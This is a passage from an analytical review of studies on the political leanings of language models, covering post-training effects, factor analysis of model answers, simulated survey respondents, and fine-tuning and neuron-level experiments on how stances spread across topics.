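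The published percentages and variances imply the following numbers of conservative answers:

| Model | Base: conservative answers | Base: variance | Post-trained: conservative answers | Post-trained: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 0.97 | 9 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 0.77 | 8 of 46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 1.00 | 9 of 46 | 0.63 |

The variance fell because there were fewer conservative answers. This drop reflects the same move to the left, so it is not further evidence that the positions became better organised. The variance would have fallen just as much if post-training had turned a centrist model into a strongly conservative one.

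A variance near 1 does not show that a base model has contradictory opinions either, because a model that barely responds to the questions would also split its answers about evenly. To guard against one form of this, the researchers left out the base version of Mistral Nemo, which always chose whichever option came first. The other three base models mostly kept their answers when the order changed.

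*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which also compared base and post-trained models, found no general gain in consistency from post-training. It tested models on political stances drawn from politicians' social media posts and measured how well a model's answers agreed across several prompts. Post-training improved agreement for Llama but lowered it from 60.8% to 49.5% for Gemma 3 and from 56.5% to 54.2% for Qwen 2.5. Much of the decline came from neutral answers, whose share rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma. When neutral and unsure answers were excluded, Gemma's agreement hardly changed and Qwen's rose from 63.0% to 70.3%. Post-training made Qwen more consistent when it took a side, though it did so less often. The study measured consistency within each issue, which doesn't show whether a model's positions on different issues fit together.

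The origin of the left-wing lean is also less settled than the results for Falcon and Qwen suggest. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. But Ceron and colleagues found the same lean, though weaker, in the OLMo 3 base model. With 2,160 answers to each statement, compared with Aldahoul and colleagues' ten, they could detect a weak lean that might not show in the single most common answer. It is safer to conclude that post-training amplifies the lean, since that fits both studies.

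### Are positions learned issue by issue?

A lean that begins in pre-training may come from the training text, so Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples from six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, another open model. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.7 to 1 in the least skewed and 6.3 to 1 in the most skewed. About 2.5% of documents in the two post-training datasets were political, compared with 5.4% in the pre-training ones, but the political material in the post-training datasets was more one-sided.

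For eight policy areas, the researchers then calculated the stance of the text as the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. They compared these stances with the models' answers to voting-advice statements. The correlation averaged 0.88 and was highest, at 0.96, for the OLMo version trained on the most one-sided data.

Much of this high correlation probably comes from how the researchers labelled the policy areas, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that models learn their position on each issue from the text about that issue. Support is left-wing in some areas, such as expanded environmental protection, and right-wing in others, such as restrictive migration policy. If both the text and the model lean left everywhere, both will have positive scores in the first kind of area and negative scores in the second, which is enough to produce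 a high correlation.

For example, suppose that support is left-wing in four areas and right-wing in the other four. Let both the text and the model lean left in every area, with a strength of either 0.4 or 0.6, and let these strengths be unrelated:

| Area | Text | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 4 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
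| 7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The correlation is 0.96, but it falls to 0 if one reverses the signs in areas 5 to 8 so that a positive number always means left. A high correlation could therefore simply mean that left-leaning text goes with left-leaning models. The pre-training datasets also had very similar stances (average correlation 0.96), so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own.

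Law and order is more informative, because it had the weakest stance both in most of the datasets and in most of the models' answers. A general left-wing lean would not explain why the same area was the exception in both. Ceron and colleagues also found that right-leaning documents paid particular attention to gun laws and law enforcement, which may be why the conservative exceptions in the American survey were so often about guns or policing. Policing scores there ranged from −0.63 to 1.45, while most models had identical scores on health care. But this is one policy area out of eight, and the researchers stress that their results are correlations. Testing the explanation would require changing the training text on one issue and retraining the model.

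### Roles that change some answers more than others

Giving a model a role can also change its position on some issues more than on others. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues had seven open models answer the Political Compass as each of 200,000 invented people. A typical description is a historian from Ankara who specialises in Turkish journalism. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 15 themes and compared each model's answers for each theme with its overall average.

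Roles connected with history, such as historian, tended to produce answers further left on economics, while business roles tended to produce answers further right. Roles connected with politics moved answers towards both extremes. The themes differed most on a small set of statements, mostly about economics. History roles made the models more likely to agree that corporations need environmental regulation and that land should not be a commodity. Business roles made them less likely to regret that drinking water has become a branded product, and more likely to agree that people who refuse work should not expect society's support.

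Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the themes shift the model's stances on particular issues rather than simply moving its whole outlook left or right. Their results rule out an equal shift on all 62 statements. But a common shift along an economic axis would also leave statements about astrology almost unchanged, so only estimates of each statement's weight on that axis could distinguish the two explanations. Some descriptions also mention political views, such as an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so the differences do not come only from occupations and hobbies.

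The researchers also added explicit political labels to the descriptions. Calling a person "right leaning authoritarian" moved all seven models towards right-wing and authoritarian answers. The label "left leaning libertarian" moved all seven towards libertarian answers, but three of the four smaller models moved right on economics, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which moved 2.8 points. All three larger models moved left on economics, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The smaller models may have responded less to the word "left" than to "libertarian", which in American usage often means a supporter of free markets.

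## What can factor analysis show about the structure of model opinions?

Several of the results so far are hard to interpret without knowing how strongly answers on each issue depend on a left–right axis. Factor analysis and related methods can estimate this from the correlations among many answers. But the resulting axis describes differences among the respondents in the study, who are usually different models or invented people rather than one model in different contexts.

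### From a table of answers to an axis

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. Survey respondents are people, but in research on language models a respondent may be a model, one run of a model, or a model playing an invented person.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from row to row. Suppose the columns are answers on taxes and immigration, scored so that higher numbers are further right and rescaled to have equal variance. If respondents who are further right on taxes also tend to be further right on immigration, the first component is the sum of the two answers and the second is the difference between them. The "variance explained" by the first component is its share of all the variation in the table. When k questions all have the same positive correlation r with each other, that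 share is

variance explained = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The percentage of variance explained by the first component means little unless one knows how many questions there were and what unrelated answers would have produced. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 75% of the variance with two questions but 51% with 50. Even two unrelated questions give 50%, because the variance is split between only two components.

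A question's loading is the correlation between respondents' answers to it and their positions on the component. If the loading is close to 1 or −1, a respondent's position almost determines the answer, and if it is close to 0, the position barely helps predict it.

Principal components summarize all the variation in the answers, including noise that affects only one question. Factor analysis tries to isolate the shared part, which it attributes to an unobserved variable. Sühr and colleagues write the model for one factor as

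answer to question i = α_i + λ_i × ξ + ε_i

This is close to the earlier formula for a model's answers, with the loading λ_i as the weight and the intercept α_i as the baseline. The respondent's position on the factor is ξ, and ε_i is everything else that affects the answer. If the ε terms are unrelated to each other and every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between the answers to two questions is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 give a correlation of 0.4. Factor analysis starts with the correlations and estimates the loadings that would produce them.

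Item response models do the same for answers in categories. For a question with two options, the usual formula is

probability of agreeing = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i × (θ − b_i)))

where θ is the respondent's position. The difficulty b_i is the position at which agreement becomes as likely as disagreement, and the discrimination a_i, which corresponds to a loading, is how sharply agreement rises around that point. A mild gun-control proposal and a strict one could have the same discrimination but very different difficulties.

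Researchers still have to decide how many axes to use and what to call them. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) made both decisions for human data from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. The system infers from past ratings which users tend to disagree, and places each user on a single axis. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two axes. Rotating the axes left every prediction unchanged, so they needed a convention and aligned the first axis with the largest source of disagreement. They interpreted the first axis as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions, based on the topics at each end.

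They accepted the second axis because it improved predictions of ratings they had left out of the fit, not just because it explained a large share of the variance. A third axis added little.

### Differences between models and changes within one

Suppose four models answer questions on two issues, first in English and then in a second language. Switching languages raises every model's score on issue 1 and lowers its score on issue 2, each by one point.

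| Model | Issue 1, English | Issue 2, English | Issue 1, second language | Issue 2, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In each language, the two issues have a correlation of 1 across the four models, and one component explains all the variance. But when the language changes, every model moves right on issue 1 and left on issue 2, so the correlation within each model is −1. The correlation across models therefore doesn't show that the two issues belong to one ideology, or that a model that moves right on issue 1 will also move right on issue 2.

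A factor found across models in a single context reflects differences in t, the overall lean in the earlier formula. It contains no information about the common shift d or the issue-specific shifts g, because the context didn't vary. In this example, d is 0 and g is +1 on one issue and −1 on the other.

Pooling the two languages doesn't solve the problem. The eight rows have a correlation of 0.82, and the first component explains 91% of the variance, because the models differ from each other more than each one changes with the language. The reversal appears only after one subtracts each model's average from its scores. Two languages are also too few for a real test, because with two rows, any two answers that both change must have a correlation of 1 or −1.

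Psychologists know this problem from research on people, where a pattern found across individuals may not hold within each one. People who exercise regularly tend to have a lower resting heart rate than people who don't, but anyone's heart rate goes up during exercise. In the early 2000s, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that a personality factor found by comparing people explains differences between them, and that showing the same factor operates within each person requires separate evidence. Peter Molenaar argued that the structure of differences between people matches the structure of variation within a person only under strict conditions, in particular that everyone follows the same model and that it stays the same over time. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions by default, since Qwen-2.5 and GPT-3.5 responded very differently to the same French questionnaire.

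A factor can also appear across models even if the issues are unrelated within each model. If several developers trained their models towards liberal answers, issue by issue, and some trained more heavily than others, the most heavily trained models would be furthest left on every issue. A strong left–right factor would then emerge, even if training on taxes had no effect on answers about immigration. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a similar finding that strong party divisions in legislatures can make votes fit a single axis even if legislators disagree on several underlying issues.

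Many political scales for models are derived mainly or entirely from data on people. Aldahoul and colleagues placed their models on an axis derived almost entirely from voters, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* built its political space from Swiss parliamentarians alone and added the models afterwards. In both cases the loadings describe which opinions go together among people.

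Running each model many times does not provide more respondents either. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fitted item response models to answers to 105 political prompts. They used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, each in its original version, a version trained on liberal material and a version trained on conservative material. To follow a rule of thumb of at least five rows per question, they ran each of the six models 105 times, for a total of 630 rows. But these rows still come from only six models, four of which the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative, so a left–right axis among them is largely the result of that training. This design suits the paper's purpose of calibrating a scale, but it does not provide evidence that the opinions of ordinary models are organised in the same way.

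Wachter and colleagues also modelled refusals separately from the left–right direction of answers, and found that the original models often avoided taking a side. If researchers count refusals as neutral answers, differences in how often models refuse can look like differences in ideology.

### A dominant factor that is not an ideology

The largest factor across models may have little to do with what the questionnaires were designed to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, mainly on personality, emotions, thinking styles, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%.

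By the formula above, the first component would explain 47.1% of the variance if every pair of questionnaires had a correlation of about 0.46. With 45 unrelated scores and 50 models, it would typically explain only about 8% by chance, so the models clearly differ in some general way. The method may have made this difference look larger, however, because Plisiecki and colleagues based each questionnaire's score on the main way the same models differed on it. If a general response habit was the largest difference on many questionnaires, their scores would all tend to reflect it. The 47.1% therefore applies to these summary scores, not to the individual answers.

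To interpret the component, the researchers had three psychology interns rate 300 of the statements without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the component were more likely to agree with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to agree with socially desirable statements. The association with social desirability was stronger (−0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life). Six rated properties together explained only 22% of the variation in how closely the statements were related to the component, so this interpretation is incomplete.

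When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on some statements. A score that gave more weight to those statements, calculated from the original answers, correlated at 0.86 with the component. This further suggests that the models differ partly in how willing they are to attribute human experiences to themselves. The difference does not simply follow the developer, since GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models.

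These questionnaires contained little about public policy, so the results do not show which factor would explain the most variance in political answers. But they show that a factor can explain nearly half of the variance without being an ideology. Social desirability could easily affect political tests too. On a question about racial equality, for instance, the socially approved answer is usually the liberal one, so models that differ in how strongly they favour approved answers could appear to differ in ideology.

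A factor can also be highly reproducible yet predict behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that language models have, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras asked 25 models each question 30 times and found five factors. Each model's runs were weighted so that together they counted as one row, which avoided treating repeated runs as new respondents. Analysing only the models' average answers produced the same factors.

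Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' responses to ordinary requests. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings averaged 0.09 across the five factors, and was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably. With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the average is low enough to rule out a moderate relationship. Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar gap in politics, where a model's survey answers did not predict which side it would support in conversation.

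### Repeated runs and invented people

To study structure within one model, researchers need its answers to vary. The simplest way to get variation is to run the same questionnaire many times. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models, varying the setting that controls randomness. It used two personality questionnaires, one on six general traits and the other on "dark" traits such as psychopathy, and compared the results with answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom.

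The researchers could not analyse one version of GPT-4 because it gave the same answer to some questions in every run. On the dark-traits questionnaire, the other two models' answers were too weakly correlated to justify looking for factors. On the general questionnaire, the researchers first tested the expected six-factor structure. It fitted the human answers only moderately well, but for GPT-3.5 the analysis gave impossible correlations above 1, and for the other version of GPT-4 it did not reach a solution. When the researchers let the data determine the factors, those from the human answers mostly grouped related questions, while those from the models' answers were largely arbitrary.

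Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the human traits may not exist in these models. The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. A person who filled in the same questionnaire 401 times would also vary somewhat, and there is no reason to expect that variation to follow the differences between extraverts and introverts. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, pointing out that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. They treat a model as a population and each run as a member drawn from it.

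Repeated runs are even less useful when researchers ask each question in a new conversation, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did with the Political Compass. Nothing then connects a model's tenth answer on taxes with its tenth answer on immigration, so the two can correlate only by chance. Asking everything in one conversation connects the answers, but some of that connection may come from the model keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones.

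Another way to get variation is to tell the model to answer as different people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave 100 short descriptions, such as "I love to hike", to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and had each model complete a 60-question test designed to measure five personality traits. In human samples, the questions about each trait load on a separate component, and statements with opposite meanings have loadings with opposite signs. None of the models reproduced this pattern, and only GPT-4 showed some separation of opposite statements. In another test, the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Such a general tendency to agree can produce correlations unrelated to the trait.

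Invented people are not independent respondents the way survey participants are. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models (2023)* did not use conventional factor analysis for its main tests of validity, partly for this reason, since it had reused the same descriptions of invented people across many prompts with different instructions.

Prompts that tell a model to answer as someone with a specific value give much more human-like results. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire on 19 values that form a circle in human data. Neighbouring values, such as independence and novelty, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as independence and conformity, conflict. The researchers gave six models the questionnaire 300 times with each of several prompts. The standard instructions did not produce answers like those of a human population.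 But when each prompt assigned the model a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, the correlations among the other values closely resembled the human circle. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) also recovered the human pattern with every model it tested, and the match improved when the mix of values in the simulated population followed human data.

These models have evidently learned which values go together in people. But each prompt named a value, so the results show only how a model fills in a character it has been given. Its usual answers may come from a less organised set of values.

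### Simulated voters

The same distinction applies to politics. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, started with data from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. They gave models from three families each person's age, sex and position on a numbered left–right scale, and asked the models to make the same choices. They then used the choices to place the people and the proposals on a two-dimensional map, a method related to the factor models described above.

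In Chile, the researchers tested whether a simulated voter's position on the map, together with basic background information, could predict which side of the political scale the person was on. With one Qwen model, the prediction was correct 92.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for real voters' own choices. The left–right structure came from the prompt, which stated each voter's left–right position. When the researchers removed that position, accuracy for all three models in this test fell to between 52% and 56%, below the 57.3% achieved by always guessing the larger group.

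The models still seemed to have some organised knowledge of politics. When the prompt gave a person's political position as a single number on a scale, that number changed the models' choices on many different proposals in a recognizable left–right pattern. In the terms used earlier, it caused something like a common shift. Without it, the prompt contained only the person's age and sex, and such background information was a poor guide to the real voters' politics as well. The test cannot show whether the models would organise their answers along the same axis without such a cue.

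Even with the cue, the pattern depended on details of the prompt. The original prompts did not explain which end of the scale was left. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right" for the Qwen model, 20–28% of its choices changed. They also compared which proposals divided left and right among simulated voters in Chile with those that divided real voters there. The correlation was −0.44 without the labels and 0.41 with them, so the unlabelled prompts had led Qwen to partly reverse the country's political divisions. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed 12–31% of the models' choices across the three countries.

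The simulated voters were much more alike than the real ones. In the main comparisons, the variance in their positions on the map was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among real voters, and adding the labels did not close the gap. Part of this is due to the prompts, which gave the model only three facts about each voter and so little basis for distinguishing similar voters. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

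### Do simulated opinions fit together too well?

Richer prompts can cause a different error by making simulated people's opinions too predictable. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones from three American surveys. The prompts gave each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Depending on the model and survey, the simulated respondents' answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

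Bang and colleagues connect this result to Converse's finding that most citizens' opinions are only loosely related to one another. The models seem to have simulated a public made up largely of committed partisans. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol produced the most extreme results. Unlike the other two models, it answered all the questions for each simulated person at once, and this could have made its answers more consistent.

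Adding randomness lowered the correlations but did not make the simulated people more realistic. If only a share R of the variance in each of two answers is stable and the rest is noise, then

observed correlation = R × correlation between the stable parts

A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.3 when half of the variance is noise, even though the underlying opinions are just as closely connected. Bang and colleagues found this problem with common remedies such as higher randomness, longer life stories and instructions to be diverse. With one Qwen model, these remedies produced answers that were only 33% to 59% as repeatable as those of real people surveyed twice, ten days apart.

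Giving each simulated person lasting differences from their party, such as being more liberal on taxes than most like-minded people, worked better. People described as less interested in politics received more of these differences. On the survey used to develop the method, this brought Qwen's correlations between subjects to about 1.1 times the human level and kept its answers nearly as stable as real people's. Adding irrelevant details about hobbies and routines worked less well, so longer descriptions alone do not explain the improvement.

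Excess consistency also appears outside American politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 questions about work as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, but their answers were more coherent and less varied than those of the real employees. The best model scored 0.81 on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, while a statistical method that reproduced the distributions and correlations in other employees' answers, without using a language model, scored 0.82.

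Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the factor loadings of models and people on a questionnaire about engagement at work. For 10 of the 37 models, the match was no better than randomly shuffling the questions might produce. The shuffled comparison is needed because two sets of loadings that are all high and positive will look similar in any order. So finding one strong factor in both people and models doesn't show that the same questions define it.

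Bang and colleagues' findings are compatible with the mixed positions that Aldahoul and colleagues found in models such as Mistral Large, because Bang and colleagues told their models which party and ideology to represent, while Aldahoul and colleagues assigned neither. A model can reproduce a party's positions quite strictly when asked to and still combine liberal and conservative positions when it answers without a party label.

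### Using languages and wordings as rows

To test whether one model's ideology moves as a whole, researchers would put contexts in the rows and issues in the columns, and analyse each model separately. Several studies come close to this design:

| Study | Rows within one model | Difference from the design |
|---|---|---|
| Peereboom and colleagues | Repeated runs | Personality questions, no change of context |
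| Rozen and colleagues | Runs with assigned values or identities | Values, not policy issues |
| Fuentes-Jofre and Candia | Simulated voters | Political positions supplied in the prompt |

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had far more rows, one for each invented person, but did not estimate a factor. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains (2026)* did fit a model with hidden variables, using political survey answers that a language model generated under controlled changes. Its questions follow a human survey in which each respondent saw only one pair of topics, such as trade and regulation. This limits what the paper can show about links between distant issues. *The Assistant Axis (2026)* ran a principal component analysis with several hundred roles as rows, but its columns were measurements of a model's internal activity, not political answers. Between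 4 and 19 components were needed to explain 70% of the variance between roles, depending on the model.

None of these analyses estimates factors from one model's stances on many issues, using languages, wordings and apparent askers as the rows. Some existing data could be used for part of this. The 300 prompt variants that Debevc and colleagues have for each model and role could be the rows, but their analysis of these variants concerns the two overall scores. Chupilkin's 112 languages would provide plenty of rows, but all 20 of his statements were about the same war.

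The number of contexts limits what such an analysis can show. If a model is tested in only three languages, subtracting its average on each issue leaves at most two components, so the first must explain at least half of the variance however the issues behave. With dozens of contexts, researchers could estimate the loadings from some contexts and test them on the rest. In each test context, they would use the changes on some issues to predict the changes on the others. These predictions should be accurate if a common shift accounts for most of the variation, but little better than predicting no change if issue-specific shifts dominate. Repeated runs would show how much of the prediction error is due to noise.

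Researchers would also have to separate political shifts from changes in answering style. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) applies a suitable method to 74.9 million ratings of words by ten models. The method divides the variation in ratings into general differences between words, each model's tendency to give high or low ratings overall, and each model's distinctive reactions to particular words. A similar analysis of political data could separate a context's effect on all ratings from its effects on particular issues. The questionnaire would still need both left-worded and right-worded statements.

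The choice of contexts would still affect the result. If most of the rows described liberal or conservative users, the first component would probably be a left–right axis. If most were languages the model handles poorly, the first component might only reflect how well the model understood the questions. A stricter test would estimate the loadings from changes in the user's stated politics, then check whether they also predict which answers change together when the questionnaire is translated.

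## Do fine-tuning and internal measurements reveal a shared political factor?

Researchers can test whether changing a model's stance on taxes also changes its stance on crime by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Correlations among the model's answers do not show this. If researchers train a model only on economics and its answers about crime move in the same political direction, something in the model must connect the two issues, because the examples contained nothing about crime. This is close to what Converse called dynamic constraint, where a change in one opinion brings changes in others.

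### Training on economics alone

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat ran this experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one favours taxing capital gains and wealth. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers used keyword filters and manual review to keep out other subjects. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

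They then asked the copies about ten other topics and had a language model score the political lean of each answer. For each topic they calculated

shift = average lean of the trained copy − average lean of the original model

Their first measure, breadth, is the range of topics on which this shift differs significantly from zero. The second, amplification, is how much more the answers move after training than after prompting. For the prompting comparison, they put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and told the model to keep the same perspective and values on all topics.

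The table shows how far the answers moved in the direction of the examples. A negative number means that they moved the other way.

| Topic | Right-wing training | Right-wing prompt | Left-wing training | Left-wing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Criminal justice | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Environment | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Health and medicine | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
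| Cultural taste | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Average of the ten other topics | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Training on economics moved the model's stances on the other topics almost as far as its stance on economics, as expected if the shift is common to all topics. The left-trained and right-trained copies ended up 0.50 points apart on economics and between 0.34 and 0.51 points apart on each of the other ten topics.

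Prompting had less uniform effects. The left-wing examples moved the other topics nearly as far as economics. The right-wing examples moved economics by 0.21 points but hardly affected the other topics, despite the instruction to apply the same values everywhere. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a cheap way to preview which way training will move a model, but it works much better for the left-wing examples than for the right-wing ones. Similar changes in GPT-4.1's economic stance can therefore extend to other issues or not, depending on how researchers produce them. The amount of material may also matter, since the prompt contained five examples and the training set 200.

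### How much of the shift is political?

Several controls support a political explanation. The copies' answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved, so the training did not push every answer one way. The pattern also appeared when the copies had to choose between two fixed answers, which requires no judge. But the effect was smaller in other tests. In Google's Gemma 3, the same training moved answers on other topics by only 0.04 points to the right and 0.09 to the left. On questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's partisan score fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and rose to 0.07 after left-wing training, both in the expected direction.

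Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so some of the rightward shift must come from something other than right-wing arguments, such as the subject of economics or the academic style. Comparing the left-trained and right-trained copies avoids this problem because both learned from academic answers to the same questions.

The balanced copy matters even more for the paper's most striking result, that the training led to extreme political statements. On 85 prompts designed to draw out far-right views, the right-trained copy scored 0.28 for extremity on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.09 for the original model. But the balanced copy also scored 0.28, and the right-trained copy scored slightly higher, 0.31, on prompts designed to draw out far-left views. These scores seem to reflect a general loss of restraint. The answers to eight open questions, such as "What do you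 think about immigrants?", are more informative. The judge classed 28% of the right-trained copy's answers as extreme, compared with 1% of the left-trained copy's and none of the balanced copy's.

The effect weakened when Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples on subjects such as programming. The left-trained copy still moved significantly on all ten topics, but by about half as much as before. The right-trained copy moved significantly on only two, science and the environment.

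### A political axis or a type of speaker?

Something other than a political axis may connect a model's answers across topics. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 150 answers about musical taste in the voice of a snobbish admirer of classical music. That copy moved right on personal relationships (by 0.18 points) and education (0.09), but left on the environment (0.09) and non-Western politics (0.08). A single left–right shift would not produce this combination. More plausibly, GPT-4.1 picked up a type of speaker, something like an old-fashioned professor, and answered other questions as that person might.

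The researchers also asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Right-trained copies were more likely to choose right, clockwise and starboard, and left-trained copies were more likely to choose left and anticlockwise. Answers about east and west did not change. These results are harder to explain by political ideas, so the connection probably comes from the word "right" itself.

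Data that look unpolitical can have similar effects. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who emphasises diversity and systemic causes, moved GPT-4.1's answers on other topics to the left by 0.15 points, compared with 0.17 for the left-wing economics answers. Neither workplace advice nor musical taste logically requires a particular position on criminal justice. GPT-4.1 must have learned from human text that certain opinions and ways of speaking tend to go together, much as Converse thought people do.

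### General and topic-specific neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched four small Llama and Qwen models for the neurons that spread a change in political stance from one topic to another. Neurons are the individual units of a network, and their activations (levels of activity) depend on the text the model is processing.

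For each of six topics, including crime, immigration and the economy, the researchers trained one copy of a model on left-wing answers and another on right-wing answers. They ran both copies on the same text and compared the activations of each neuron at every token, which is a word or part of a word:

score = √(sum of squared differences in activation / number of tokens)

A high score means the neuron behaves very differently in the left-wing and right-wing copies. For each of the six topics, the researchers listed the highest-scoring 5% of neurons. They called the neurons on all six lists "general political neurons" and the remaining neurons on each list "topic-specific neurons" for that topic.

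The general group contained about 4.35% of all neurons, so roughly 87% of each topic's list was common to all six. This overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared political factor, because some neurons may change a lot after training on any subject. The term "topic-specific" is also loose, since a neuron on five of the six lists would count as specific to each of those five topics.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the neurons' effects by recording their activations in a right-trained copy and inserting them into the original model while it wrote its answers. The general neurons' activations moved answers to the right across topics, while the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on the topic in question. The general group was nearly seven times as large, which could explain some of its wider effect.

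In a second test, they froze the general neurons during right-wing training, so training could not change the weights through which these neurons affect the rest of the model. They call this inhibiting the neurons, but the neurons stay active. The researchers then measured the spillover, which is the typical change in stance on the five topics that were not in the training data. Stances run from −1 to +1.

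In Llama 3.1 8B, the spillover averaged 0.63 points with normal training, 0.42 with the general neurons frozen, and 0.69 with randomly chosen neurons frozen instead. The answers on the trained topic still moved to the right in all three cases. Averaged over topics, freezing the general neurons reduced the spillover by 33% to 40%, depending on the model. The paper reports about 20%, which for three of the four models matches the drop in points (about 0.2) rather than the relative reduction.

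These results suggest that the model's answers on different political topics have both shared and separate causes. Freezing the general neurons reduced the spillover more than freezing random ones, which should not have happened if the topics had nothing in common inside the model. But more than half of the spillover remained. If the general neurons controlled all political answers, freezing them should have removed most of it and also prevented the change on the trained topic. Some of the remaining spillover may come from shared components that the method missed, or from other neurons that took over during training.

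The topics also overlap, so training on one would affect answers on another even if the model had no general political outlook. One training question about crime is whether the justice system treats black people less fairly than white people, so a model trained on crime has also learned something about race. The stances may be exaggerated too, because the prompts asked for an answer with a political leaning and the judge could only label each answer left or right.

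### A partisan direction inside Llama

A concept may also be spread over many neurons. At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents a piece of text as 4,096 numbers, called activations. A weighted combination of these numbers is called a direction. Researchers often look for directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labeled by the author's party. In the early layers, the probes did little better than chance. By layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

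This does not show that the model has a single political axis, because a probe with two labels always produces one direction, however many differences separate the two groups. The tweets also come from politicians, whose positions on different issues correlate much more closely than most voters' do. The direction may therefore reflect how American politics is organised.

To see what the partisan direction consists of, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features from a dictionary of 32,768, of which 64 could be active at a time. Among the features most closely related to party, one responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. So the partisan direction seems to combine several narrower features.

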